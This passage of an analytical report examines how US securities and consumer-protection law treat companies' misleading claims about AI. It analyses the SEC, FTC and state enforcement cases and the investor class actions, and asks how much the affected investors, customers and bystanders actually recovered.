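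For example, a company that publishes nothing about its AI's error rate has probably not defrauded anyone under this rule. But if it announces that the AI "passed our accuracy test" and omits that the AI failed four others, it has told a half-truth. In 2026, a federal judge in New York applied this distinction to a suit by investors who alleged that the healthcare company CVS had concealed how much of its profitability depended on AI. The judge narrowed the suit but let it proceed over "actionable half-truths" about the effects of CVS's AI use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*.

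### The consumer test

The FTC's test is easier to meet. A claim or omission need only be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a material point. The FTC's policy statement (1983) defines a point as material if it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct. The agency does not have to find anyone who relied on the claim. It also does not have to prove actual injury (Fair, 2019). Intent is not part of the test, so an honest mistake can be a violation, although the seller's state of mind can matter later if the FTC seeks refunds in court.

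Materiality also works differently under FTC rules than under securities law. The FTC presumes that any express claim is material, reasoning that businesses advertise what they think customers care about. It also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. A federal appeals court upheld one of the agency's materiality findings in a case about advertisements for Doan's pills (ruling reproduced on FindLaw). Under *Basic*, by contrast, investors must show that a fact was important, even if the company stated it prominently.

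If a company aims its advertising at children or terminally ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group, rather than an average adult, would understand it. Fine print may not correct a false headline, so a footnote saying that AI makes mistakes may do little to protect a company that advertises a "98% accurate" medical chatbot. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, but it once refused to excuse a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase reinforced the seller's other inflated claims.

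The two bodies of law differ most on substantiation. Under a second FTC policy, from 1984, a company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it. A company that advertises 98 per cent accuracy without evidence breaks the law even if a later test confirms the figure, though the FTC may then decide not to bring a case. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have the tests. For other claims, the evidence it needs depends on factors such as the cost of testing, the harm a false claim would do and what experts consider reasonable. A company selling AI to detect tumours therefore needs much better evidence than one selling a photo filter. Investors have to find internal facts that contradict a claim, whereas the FTC can demand the company's evidence and win if the company has none.

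Customers can bring their own cases under state consumer laws. In 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California let part of a proposed class action over Anthropic's advertising go ahead. The plaintiffs say the company misled them about how much use they would get from the top-tier versions of its chatbot, Claude. The judge called the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*.

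### Sorting common statements about AI

The table applies these tests to five typical statements. The first four are common in marketing, and the last is an opinion.

| Statement | Likely category | When it could be unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-powered" | Fact, but the meaning is disputed | The product uses no AI, or people do the work |
| "98% accurate" | Fact | The figure is false, untested or comes from unusually easy cases |
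| "We test every model before release" | Fact | The company released a model without testing it |
| "We take safety seriously" | Puffery | Rarely, unless other claims give it a specific meaning |
| "We believe our model is the safest available" | Opinion | The speaker doesn't believe it, or never compared it with others |

It is hard to judge whether an "AI-powered" claim is false because people disagree about what counts as AI. Investors in Oddity, a beauty-technology company, allege that it overstated its AI capabilities, citing a short-seller (an investor who profits if the shares fall) who described the technology as a basic questionnaire. Bloomberg's *AI Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes* groups the case with other suits claiming that companies rebranded ordinary software as AI. A court might accept that a questionnaire with some statistics behind it is AI in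 a loose sense, but still find that the label misled investors about how new the technology was.

The seemingly precise claim "We test every model before release" could describe months of work by outside experts or ten minutes of typing questions. If a company only typed questions for ten minutes, the claim is literally true, but it may still be a half-truth if readers would reasonably expect a serious safety evaluation.

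Of the five statements, "We take safety seriously" is the legally safest for a company and the least useful to everyone else. Neither body of law gives a company much reason to replace it with a number. A number would need supporting evidence, and investors could sue over it if it proved wrong.

### Dangerous to users, immaterial to shareholders

Safety claims raise a further problem for investor law, because the people at risk are often not shareholders. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion says that it tests every model before release but releases one untested, and a fault in that model will seriously injure 40 people. If each of them has a one-in-four chance of winning $5 million in court, the expected cost to the company is 40 × 0.25 × $5 million = $50 million, or 0.01 per cent of its value. A court could reasonably find the lie immaterial to investors despite the injuries.

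The same $50 million would be 10 per cent of the value of a company worth $500 million, and that company's investors would very likely have a case, even though the injuries are identical. Investor law therefore protects least against a given harm when the company is large, and large companies often have the most users.

The FTC's test avoids this problem for customers, since it treats safety claims as material without comparing the harm with the company's value. It does less for bystanders because it concerns what consumers choose and do, and a person whose website an AI system hacks has made no choice about that system. The FTC could still protect bystanders indirectly by stopping a false safety claim that misled customers.

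One objection is that harm to users and strangers eventually harms shareholders too. Victims sue, regulators impose fines and customers leave, so a sensible investor would care about safety from the start. The Vale case gives this some support. Velikodny describes how the mining company publicly relied on a dam-safety standard that its internal documents showed to be largely theoretical, and the SEC treated those assurances as a matter for investors. Materiality also doesn't depend only on the amount of money involved. A small false statement can be material if it hides a larger pattern, and if a company lied about safety tests, investors might reasonably worry about what else it had lied about. The objection is strongest for a company that sells its AI to hospitals or banks on the promise of safety, because its revenue depends on customers believing that promise.

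But the share price reflects only the harm that the company is expected to pay for. Some victims never learn that an AI system caused their injury, and others can't prove it or can't afford to sue. Harm may also appear years later, after today's shareholders have sold. The SEC brought its case against Vale after the dam had collapsed. The case shows that a disaster can lead to an investor case, but not that investors had priced in the danger beforehand.

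The gap is widest for catastrophes, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose the $500 billion developer creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million, or 0.1 per cent of the company's value. Even if courts worked perfectly and victims took everything the company owned, nine-tenths of the expected harm would fall on other people. Suing to stop such a risk before disaster strikes also seems difficult, judging by the doubts lawyers express in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

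The objection therefore holds for harms that are visible, traceable and large relative to the company, but small enough for it to pay for. To cover other harms, a law would have to prohibit false safety statements whether or not they matter to investors or customers. California now does this for the largest AI developers' statements about catastrophic risk.

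## Enforcement records: cases brought on behalf of investors

If rules against deception about AI help anyone, they should help investors, because the SEC and criminal prosecutors can bring cases on their behalf and investors can sue as a group. Four cases from 2024 and 2025 are a fair test of whether the rules help them.

### Delphia and Global Predictions

According to the SEC, Delphia, the Toronto adviser, claimed that its clients' data made its AI better at predicting which companies were "about to make it big". Delphia planned to feed clients' social media, banking, credit-card and shopping records into the algorithms that managed their portfolios. Thomson Reuters reports that Delphia collected some client data on and off between 2019 and 2023 but never used any of it to invest.

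Velikodny writes that Delphia admitted during an SEC examination that it had not built the system. According to Mayer Brown (2024), the firm then corrected some of its false statements but kept making others, which the SEC blamed on the lack of a clear process for approving advertisements.

Delphia's clients were ordinary savers and five pooled investment funds. It is hard to say what they lost, because their portfolios may have done no worse than they would have with the promised AI, though some clients had given Delphia personal data for a benefit that didn't exist. When the SEC announced Delphia's $225,000 penalty, it did not mention a fund for victims or a refund of fees.

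Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm whose settlement the SEC announced the same day, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found both claims false or misleading, and the firm paid $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters* reports that the firm's website also claimed $6 billion of assets under management, while its annual regulatory filing listed zero. Advisers' annual filings are public, so a client who looked the firm up could have found the discrepancy. The zero also suggests that few people had trusted the firm with their savings. The SEC also said that a clause in the firm's contract limiting its liability to clients was not allowed.

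### Presto Automation

Presto sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-throughs. Until September 2022, every unit in use ran on another supplier's AI, while Presto called it "our technology", according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto then introduced its own version, which only turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in places including the Philippines and India read the text and typed in every order, but Presto told investors in five registration statements that the product eliminated "human order taking".

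Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent, but it counted an intervention only when restaurant staff stepped in. If overseas workers typed in 100 orders and restaurant staff helped with four, the rate would be 96 per cent, even though the AI had completed none alone. In January 2023 an executive objected that Presto was giving investors its accuracy figure without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

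Presto began to correct these claims only after it learned that the SEC was investigating, and the correction took three filings. In October 2023 it disclosed that people entered and checked orders. On 17 November it said that over 70 per cent of orders needed human help. On 14 December it explained that this figure came from a few restaurants testing a newer version, and that at most locations the share was 100 per cent. An analyst who covered the stock learned how much of the work people did only from the November filing. Anyone who relied on that filing overestimated the product for nearly four weeks.

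Some professional investors had noticed other gaps in Presto's disclosures. In December 2022 an asset manager urged the company to be open about having only one commercial deployment of Presto Voice and no patented technology. The asset manager had met Presto's executives, which someone buying a few shares through an app could not have arranged to do.

Institutions and wealthy individuals bought about $55.5 million of Presto's shares in September 2022 and $9.5 million in May 2023, and the public could buy shares on Nasdaq. The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but took its poor finances into account, and The D&O Diary notes that the SEC imposed no civil penalty. The order covered only the company, so no executive paid anything under it either.

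Investors got no money from the order. A week earlier, Presto Automation (2025) had announced the sale of its assets to a group that included its former lender. The sale followed an auction under Article 9, the US rules for loans secured on a borrower's property. Such a sale pays secured lenders before shareholders, so a fine could have reduced whatever was left for the investors the SEC was trying to protect.

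### Nate

Before a venture capital fund invested in Nate in 2020, one of its employees asked the founder, Alberto Saniger, how often people had to step in. Saniger gave a success rate of 93 to 97 per cent, and above 99 per cent for the company's target customers. The SEC (2025) alleges in its complaint that workers were completing virtually every order by hand.

The fund had also tested the app by buying something, and the purchase appeared to work. According to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. Few employees could have warned the investors. Prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard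 showing the automation rate and told staff the data was a trade secret.

In June 2021 an employee confirmed to Saniger that the rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, including another $5.4 million from the fund that had asked about failures.

A year later, an article in The Information, a technology news site, cast doubt on Nate's AI. The company could not raise more money and closed in January 2023. The article may have protected potential investors, but it came too late for those who had already put in over $42 million. The SEC and prosecutors filed their cases in April 2025, more than two years after Nate closed.

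The four investors in the SEC's complaint had received nothing back by then. The agency wants Saniger to give up any gains, pay penalties and stay off the boards of public companies, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). It alleges that he sold $3 million of his own shares. If a court took all of that and gave it to investors, they would recover about 7 per cent of what they had put in. A criminal conviction could also lead to an order to repay victims, but they would receive only money that Saniger still has.

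The two firms that paid penalties were those whose clients' losses were smallest or hardest to measure. Investors had put more than $107 million into Presto and Nate, and neither company could repay them when the SEC filed its cases. This may be common, because a false claim about AI is often easiest to see when the business is failing and can no longer pay. Later investors were better informed, because the SEC's investigation meant that anyone considering Presto's shares in 2024 could read how many orders human workers handled.

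### How private suits end

Investors in public companies can also bring a class action for everyone who bought shares during a certain period. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), which draws on a database run with Stanford Law School, counts seven AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. The total since 2020 is 72.

Many of these suits are not about AI washing. For example, five of the 15 from 2026 involve data centres. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) counted 51 suits from 2020 to 2025, after removing some cases with no specific allegation about AI. Of these, 33 included claims that a company had overstated its AI, 18 that it had hidden risks or limits, and six that an AI system had failed. Some suits included more than one kind of claim. Charles River Associates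 (2026) likewise found that AI washing is an important AI-related allegation but not the only one.

Suits over hidden risks often accuse a company of warning that something might go wrong when it already had. Investors say The Trade Desk, an advertising company, described the risks of its new AI platform in general terms after customers had begun having trouble with it. Such cases may be harder to win after a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the clothing retailer Gap in May 2026. Gap had warned that it might misjudge demand when it allegedly already had. The judges reasoned that investors know every clothing retailer sometimes misjudges demand. An AI company might now argue that investors also know every new AI product has problems at first.

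Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examined the nine early rulings on suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. Judges dismissed at least part of every suit. Allegations that a company had hidden human work did comparatively well. GigaCloud, an online wholesaler, had advertised "complex AI software", and a judge let investors sue over that description because employees said the company relied on manual calculations. Investors suing General Motors could also pursue a claim over the statement that its Cruise cars drove with "the human out of the loop".

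Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) gives Cornerstone's dismissal rates for older suits, shown here with the number of AI-related suits filed each year.

| Year filed | AI-related suits | AI-related suits dismissed | Other suits dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 38% | 56% |
| 2022 | 6 | 33% | 51% |
| 2023 | 7 | 57% | 46% |

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* reports that courts dismiss AI suits less often than other suits, which fits the first two rows but not the last. Cooley suggests that judges have become more familiar with AI. But the percentages represent about three, two and four dismissals, so one or two different rulings would erase the trend.

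Shah and colleagues found that only eight suits had settled by the end of January 2026. The median settlement was about $4.1 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions in general. The average was about $33 million because one company, the self-driving truck developer TuSimple, paid $189 million, more than 70 per cent of the total. Most of the recent suits are too new to have settled, since a typical securities suit takes over three years to settle.

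Investors must also show how much a false statement raised the share price. In July 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let investors sue Boeing as a class because their expert had not explained how to calculate this. The amount is hard to calculate for AI claims because a company's share price may rise on general enthusiasm about AI, whatever the company says about its own AI.

When a case settles, the company or its insurers usually pay. People who bought shares during the period the case covers and have since sold them can gain from the settlement, while those who still hold their shares bear part of the cost.

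### Apple's delayed Siri features

Apple promoted AI improvements to Siri, its voice assistant, in 2024 and postponed some of them in 2025. Shareholders and phone buyers then sued separately. According to Shah and colleagues, the shareholders allege that Apple marketed the features without a working prototype or any reasonable basis for thinking it could deliver them. Chief Investment Officer's *Securities Fraud, ERISA Class Action Settlements Surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the law firm Duane Morris cites the shareholders' suit as an example of litigation over AI claims.

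The shareholders' complaint is about the price they paid for shares, while the phone buyers' is about the product. For example, if a customer pays $800 for a phone that would have sold for $750 without the promised features, the customer has lost $50 whatever happens to Apple's shares. If an investor buys a share for $200 after the announcement, and news of the delay cuts its price to $190, the investor may have a claim for $10. An investor who bought before the announcement and kept the share has no such claim, because the announcement did not affect the price they paid.

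The shareholders must also meet harder legal tests than the phone buyers, including proving intent. Apple could argue that its promises about features were forecasts, but that argument is much weaker if the company implied that the features already worked.

A single disclosure might not have served both customers and investors. A clear notice in the shop that the features were not ready and had no certain release date could have helped a customer decide whether to wait. An investor would have wanted to know how far along the features were and how many phone sales depended on them. Compensation can also put the two groups' interests in conflict, since Apple no longer has the money it pays to phone buyers for its shareholders.

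### Comparing AI talk with practice and share prices

Lawsuits cover only a small fraction of companies. Researchers can cover many more by comparing how often companies mention AI in their filings with signs that they work on it, such as job advertisements, patents or employees' skills. A company that mentions AI often but hires nobody to work on it looks suspicious.

Nate and Presto show how such a comparison could go wrong. Nate hired a team of data scientists, so it would have looked genuine. Presto's early product ran on real AI licensed from a supplier, so a study that counted only Presto's own AI engineers might have classed the product as fake. This design is better at showing whether AI claims have grown faster than investment across an industry than at identifying a particular company that lied.

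An event study compares how a share price moves after an announcement with how it would probably have moved otherwise. If a company's shares rise 4 per cent after an AI announcement on a day when similar companies' shares rise 1 per cent, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. Averaging over hundreds of announcements reduces the influence of unrelated news. The result can show that investors care about AI claims, which is relevant to whether those claims are material, but it can't show that investors were misled, because true claims can also raise the price.

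The two designs are more useful together. Researchers could test whether shares rise as much for companies that only talk about AI as for those that also invest in it, and whether the first group's shares later fall back. If empty talk never raised the price, that would suggest analysts and other intermediaries already recognized it as empty. If the price rose and the gains later vanished, investors who bought on the news would have needed better protection.

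Companies facing AI-related suits filed in the first half of 2026 lost $385 billion in market value when the periods covered by the suits ended. Price falls at the end of a false claim seem like more direct evidence, but Cornerstone Research warns that this figure does not measure damages, because it includes the effect of all other news on those days. On a broader measure, which runs from each company's highest value during the period, two suits account for over 90 per cent of the AI-related losses. In Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest also notes the influence of a few very large cases.

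Lawyers also have reason to choose cases in which the shares fell sharply. The typical fall in all securities suits filed in that half-year was 23 per cent. An average taken from lawsuits would therefore probably exaggerate how far a share price falls when an ordinary false claim about AI comes to light.

### What court records leave out

Court records show which companies someone caught or accused, but not how many others lied or how many decided not to. This is a selection problem, because the cases on record are not a random sample.

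The number of suits doesn't show how many companies lied about AI. If 16 companies that lied are sued in one year, there could be 160 liars, each with a one-in-ten chance of being sued, or 1,600, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. The count also leaves out any company that deleted a false claim before publishing it, perhaps after reading about the Delphia case.

Some companies that lie about AI are much easier to catch than others. A class action usually requires a fall in a public share price, and often former employees who will talk. Delphia was a registered adviser, so the SEC could examine it, and Nate attracted a journalist's attention. A small private company with loyal staff and no press coverage might escape all of these checks.

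Short-sellers find some false claims too, but they profit from a fall in the share price whether or not their accusations are fair. In June 2026 a jury convicted Andrew Left, the founder of the short-selling firm Citron Research, of securities fraud. According to Cornerstone Research, prosecutors said he traded against the positions he had presented publicly.

Changes in procedure can also reduce the number of cases on record. Shah and colleagues note that in September 2025 the SEC stopped objecting to company charters that require shareholders to take claims to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so if many companies adopt such clauses, some disputes will not appear in court records.

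Random inspections would give better evidence about how common false claims are. The SEC could check the AI claims of 200 randomly chosen advisers and publish how many were untrue. Velikodny reports that examinations in 2023 found numerous advisers making unsubstantiated claims about AI, but this doesn't show what share of advisers made such claims.

A study could compare advisers' websites before and after the Delphia case to see whether the case deterred false claims about AI. The study would need to check whether the claims were accurate as well as count them, because honest firms might also have stopped mentioning AI for fear of trouble.

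### The argument over new rules

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee thinks companies need clearer instructions on what to disclose about AI. In December 2025, it recommended that companies define AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report separately on how it affects their internal operations and their dealings with consumers, where those effects are material. The committee called current practice uneven, according to EconoTimes. If every company used the same headings, analysts could compare companies more easily.

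SEC chairman Paul Atkins answered that the existing rules were "intentionally designed" to cover the material effects of any new development, including AI, according to Donohue. The enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency's main concern was accurate disclosure of material information. Reuters did not identify any company under examination. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their AI use properly, and for fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media.

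The four cases support Atkins in one respect, since the SEC needed no special AI rule to bring any of them. Its staff can also intervene with less effort than a lawsuit takes. They have sent companies letters asking how the companies validate their AI and how far they depend on suppliers, and in 2026 they plan to inspect the AI claims of advisers and other registered firms. A letter that makes a company correct its filing before anyone buys shares protects investors better than a penalty after the company has failed.

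The committee's proposal would have done little in these cases. It seems aimed at public companies, and only Presto among the four firms was public. Presto could have defined AI correctly and described its board's oversight while still hiding the workers who typed in the orders. Investors needed a figure with a fixed meaning, such as the share of orders that no person anywhere had handled.

A stronger argument for a new rule is that it could reach companies that say nothing. Since the Macquarie ruling, pure silence has been punishable mostly by the SEC, and a specific duty to disclose would make an omission easier to prove. The committee would require the separate reports only where AI's effects are material, which weakens this advantage because a silent company could still argue that the effects were immaterial.

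Velikodny also proposes that the SEC require audit trails for algorithms. A log showing whether software or a person completed each order would have exposed both Presto and Nate, provided that someone outside the company had checked that it was genuine. Requiring every company that uses AI to keep such a log would be expensive, and most of the logs would go unread. A narrower rule could cover only companies that advertise an automation rate to investors, requiring them to keep the records behind it and show them to an independent auditor.

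## Enforcement records: cases brought on behalf of consumers

Few people hire a lawyer over a disappointing subscription, so customers depend on public enforcers even more than investors do. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer", and another was against Rytr, whose software could write product reviews. The other three were against companies that sold online shops, claiming AI would make the shops profitable.

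The FTC's campaign continued after the change of administration in 2025, but lawyers disagree about its size. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen AI-washing cases that the FTC started in 2025. DLA Piper (2026), in *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"*, counts three between April 2025 and early February 2026. The periods differ, but the two probably also disagree about which fraud cases count as AI cases. Many of the recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, and Fleischaker notes that the FTC holds those claims to the same standard as advertising to the public.

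### DoNotPay

DoNotPay told people they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and promised to replace the legal industry. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, using only the owner's email address. The FTC alleged that the website check did not work and that the company employed no lawyers. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

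The central charge was a lack of evidence, so the FTC didn't have to measure how good the chatbot's documents were, and subscribers still had no accuracy figure when the case ended.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to go further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear disclaimers about possible errors and a detailed explanation of how the AI works. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC (2025) declined, replying that DoNotPay must now have competent and reliable evidence before it makes claims about its legal services. DoNotPay can comply by dropping the comparison with lawyers and making no claims about accuracy. New subscribers would then know little more than earlier ones did.

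The order became final in January 2025. Its $193,000 was for consumer redress. Split among a hypothetical 10,000 subscribers, that would come to $19.30 each. Someone who subscribed in 2021 might not receive the notice about the service's limits until four years later, too late to help with a legal document they had already filed.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies has supplied its Express walk-through scanners to stadiums, hospitals and over 800 schools. It advertised that AI let the scanners detect weapons while ignoring harmless items, and do so faster than metal detectors and with 70 per cent lower labour costs. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that these claims were false or unsupported.

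In October 2022, someone stabbed a student with a seven-inch knife that a school's Evolv scanner had reportedly missed. Officials then made the system more sensitive, which led to what the FTC called "a 50% false alarm rate". That could mean either that half of the alarms were false or that half of harmless visitors set off an alarm. Evolv had promised both safety and convenience, but the FTC's complaint alleges that each sensitivity setting sacrificed one of them. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the complaint also called "weapons detection" a marketing distinction, because the scanners detect only metal.

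Schools that asked for proof could read a report from a university centre for stadium security, which Evolv called "fully independent". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarizes the FTC's allegation that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove unfavourable findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. IPVM, a firm that covers the security industry, obtained a 52-page report on the test because someone released it by mistake under a public-records request. Evolv's scanners detected only 58 per cent of knives and missed two very small handguns on two attempts, according to NBC Chicago. IPVM published the report in autumn 2022, making the figures available to schools about two years before the FTC acted.

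The settlement banned Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it returned no money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the part of the FTC Act used in this case allows only orders about present and future conduct. Ferguson, who later became the agency's chairman, thought the right to cancel was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought it exceeded that authority, because excusing a school from future payments is much like giving it a refund.

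The FTC wrote the notice that Evolv had to send schools and attached it to its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The notice said that the agency considered some of Evolv's marketing claims misleading, and it explained how to cancel within 60 days. It gave the address of an FTC web page about the case but did not mention the missed knives or the false alarms. The order did not extend the option to cancel to schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after first trying them.

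That left 65 eligible customers with 237 scanners. Five cancelled, giving up 24 scanners, and four others bought more, according to Evolv (2025).

Sixty schools may have heard the bad news and still judged the scanners worth having. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman interviewed school security officials who supported this view. One official in Madera, California, had law-enforcement officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable" before trusting the machines. An investment fund affiliated with the article's publisher held Evolv shares, so the fund stood to gain from a favourable account.

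But schools learn much more about false alarms than about missed weapons from daily use. Cera and Koppelman report that in Dorchester County, Maryland, scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans over seven months. Staff confirmed 123 weapons, or about one for every 272 alerts. Nobody knows how many weapons passed through unnoticed, since a school usually finds out about a missed knife only if someone uses it or staff find it by chance. The officials' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence about the claim that mattered most. A notice that included the 58 per cent figure would have better tested whether schools wanted to leave.

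### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The model had been trained to classify academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy.

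The comparison to a coin toss may be unfair. In the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the 53 per cent is how often the model correctly classified AI-generated text outside academia. Suppose a detector checks 100 AI texts and 100 human ones, and correctly flags 53 of the AI texts. If it flags none of the human texts, it is right 153 times out of 200, or 76.5 per cent of the time. If it also flags 47 human texts, it is right only 53 per cent of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. Both results are far below the advertised 98 per cent, but the difference between them matters to a freelance writer whose client runs an article through the software, because the writer needs to know how often it flags human work as AI-generated.

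Workado paid no money, according to Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025). It had to email eligible customers about the settlement and must keep the evidence behind any future claim. It also agreed to post a description of that evidence on the product's web page within a day of making the claim. This last duty is a small mandated disclosure that came out of a deception case. It is more useful than DoNotPay's order because rivals, journalists and customers can examine the evidence too. Workado can avoid this duty by making no claims about how well its product works. If it breaks the order, each violation can cost up to $53,088.

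### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is false or misleading output from an AI model. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would have needed definitions of "critical" and "severe" to tell the rates apart.

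In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement over these figures, which he called "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and said his press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The attorney general gave no corrected error rate in his announcement, which makes the case harder to judge than Workado's.

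There are still good reasons to doubt such a low rate. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selected summaries at random, had a second AI flag any that might contain a severe error, and sent those to a doctor. If the second AI flagged only half of the severe errors, the true rate would be at least twice the measured one. A company would also have to check about 300,000 random summaries thoroughly, and find no severe errors, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so this was possible in principle, but it would have taken doctors a very long time.

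Pieces paid nothing under the settlement. Whenever it advertises an accuracy figure, it must now define the figure and explain how it was calculated. It must also tell all current and future customers in writing about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses. A breach would itself count as initial evidence that the company had violated Texas consumer law, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. The duties last five years, with periodic monitoring by the state (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*), although Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces can ask to end them after one year.

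If a hospital learns from this information that a doctor reviewed only the summaries another AI had flagged, it can check a few hundred summaries itself or require its own staff to read every note. Of the settlements described here, the Texas one comes closest to giving buyers the quality disclosure they lacked, and the state obtained it without a new AI law. Other states are also using existing laws, particularly against AI products sold as substitutes for licensed professionals, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

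### Pupils, patients and other people who did not buy

The customer was often not the person with most to lose from a false claim.

| Product | Buyer | Others who depended on it | Who was due a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv Express | Schools | Pupils and staff | Eligible schools |
| Workado's detector | People checking texts | Writers | Eligible customers |
| Pieces' clinical software | Hospitals | Patients | Hospital customers |

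Holyoak wrote that the Evolv case also protected the children whose safety depends partly on the scanners. The order could protect them only through their schools, because it gave pupils and parents no notice and no say in whether to cancel. In its own announcement, carried in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv assured parents that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products. That is defensible in a narrow sense, since the charges concerned marketing. But a parent who read only the announcement would probably not have guessed that the FTC had alleged the scanners missed weapons in schools.

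Patients were in a similar position. Hospitals had been sending patients' data to Pieces in real time so that its software could write summaries, but the settlement did not require anyone to tell the patients that the state doubted the software's error rates. Most of them could have done little with the information, because patients can't choose a hospital's documentation software. They are better served if the hospital reads the disclosure and acts on it.

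A buyer's incentives determine whether it protects the people who rely on it. A hospital may have to pay when a false summary injures a patient, so it has a financial reason to check accuracy. Cancelling a scanner contract would embarrass a school that has told parents its entrance is safe, and replacing the scanners during the school year would be difficult. All five customers that cancelled asked to keep their scanners until the school year ended.

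### Ordinary fraud with an AI label

Three of the first five cases in Operation AI Comply involved business-opportunity schemes, in which a seller promises customers an income from a business that it will help them run. FTC staff called these cases "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Ascend Ecom charged people tens of thousands of dollars to open online shops and allegedly took at least $25 million. FBA Machine allegedly cost its customers more than $15.9 million. Its operator had earlier run the scheme as Passive Scaling and renamed it after customers demanded refunds and sued.

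Growth Cave told customers that its AI software would "automate nearly 100%" of setting up and running an online course. According to DLA Piper, the FTC alleged that customers had to upload advertisements, set appointments and write the messages themselves. But customers had mainly paid for the income the company promised, and the FTC could have sued over that promise even if the company had never mentioned AI.

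Customers lost nearly $50 million. Under settlements announced in January 2026, one co-chief executive must sell a multimillion-dollar house, and the proceeds will go to customers. The other must sell a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari. The FTC obtained judgments of $48.6 million but suspended part of them because the defendants could not pay. An operations manager's share was $35,000. If all the sales raised a hypothetical $5 million, customers would get back about a tenth of what they lost.

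Air AI sold business coaching, resale licences and a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer-service staff. It guaranteed refunds to buyers who did not earn a certain amount, typically two or three times what they had paid. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company rarely honoured the guarantee and that some customers lost as much as $250,000. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC says the operators have to pay only $50,000 for consumer relief, about 0.3% of the judgment.

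The FTC's Business Opportunity Rule already covered schemes like this. It requires sellers to give buyers a disclosure document and a statement supporting any earnings claim, and Air AI allegedly failed to provide them. A seller willing to lie about refunds is unlikely to hand over a document that exposes the lie. The rule does help afterwards, because a violation lets the FTC ask a court directly for refunds, which it could not do in the Evolv case. The FTC therefore had more power to recover money from Air AI, which could hardly pay, than from Evolv, which was still selling scanners.

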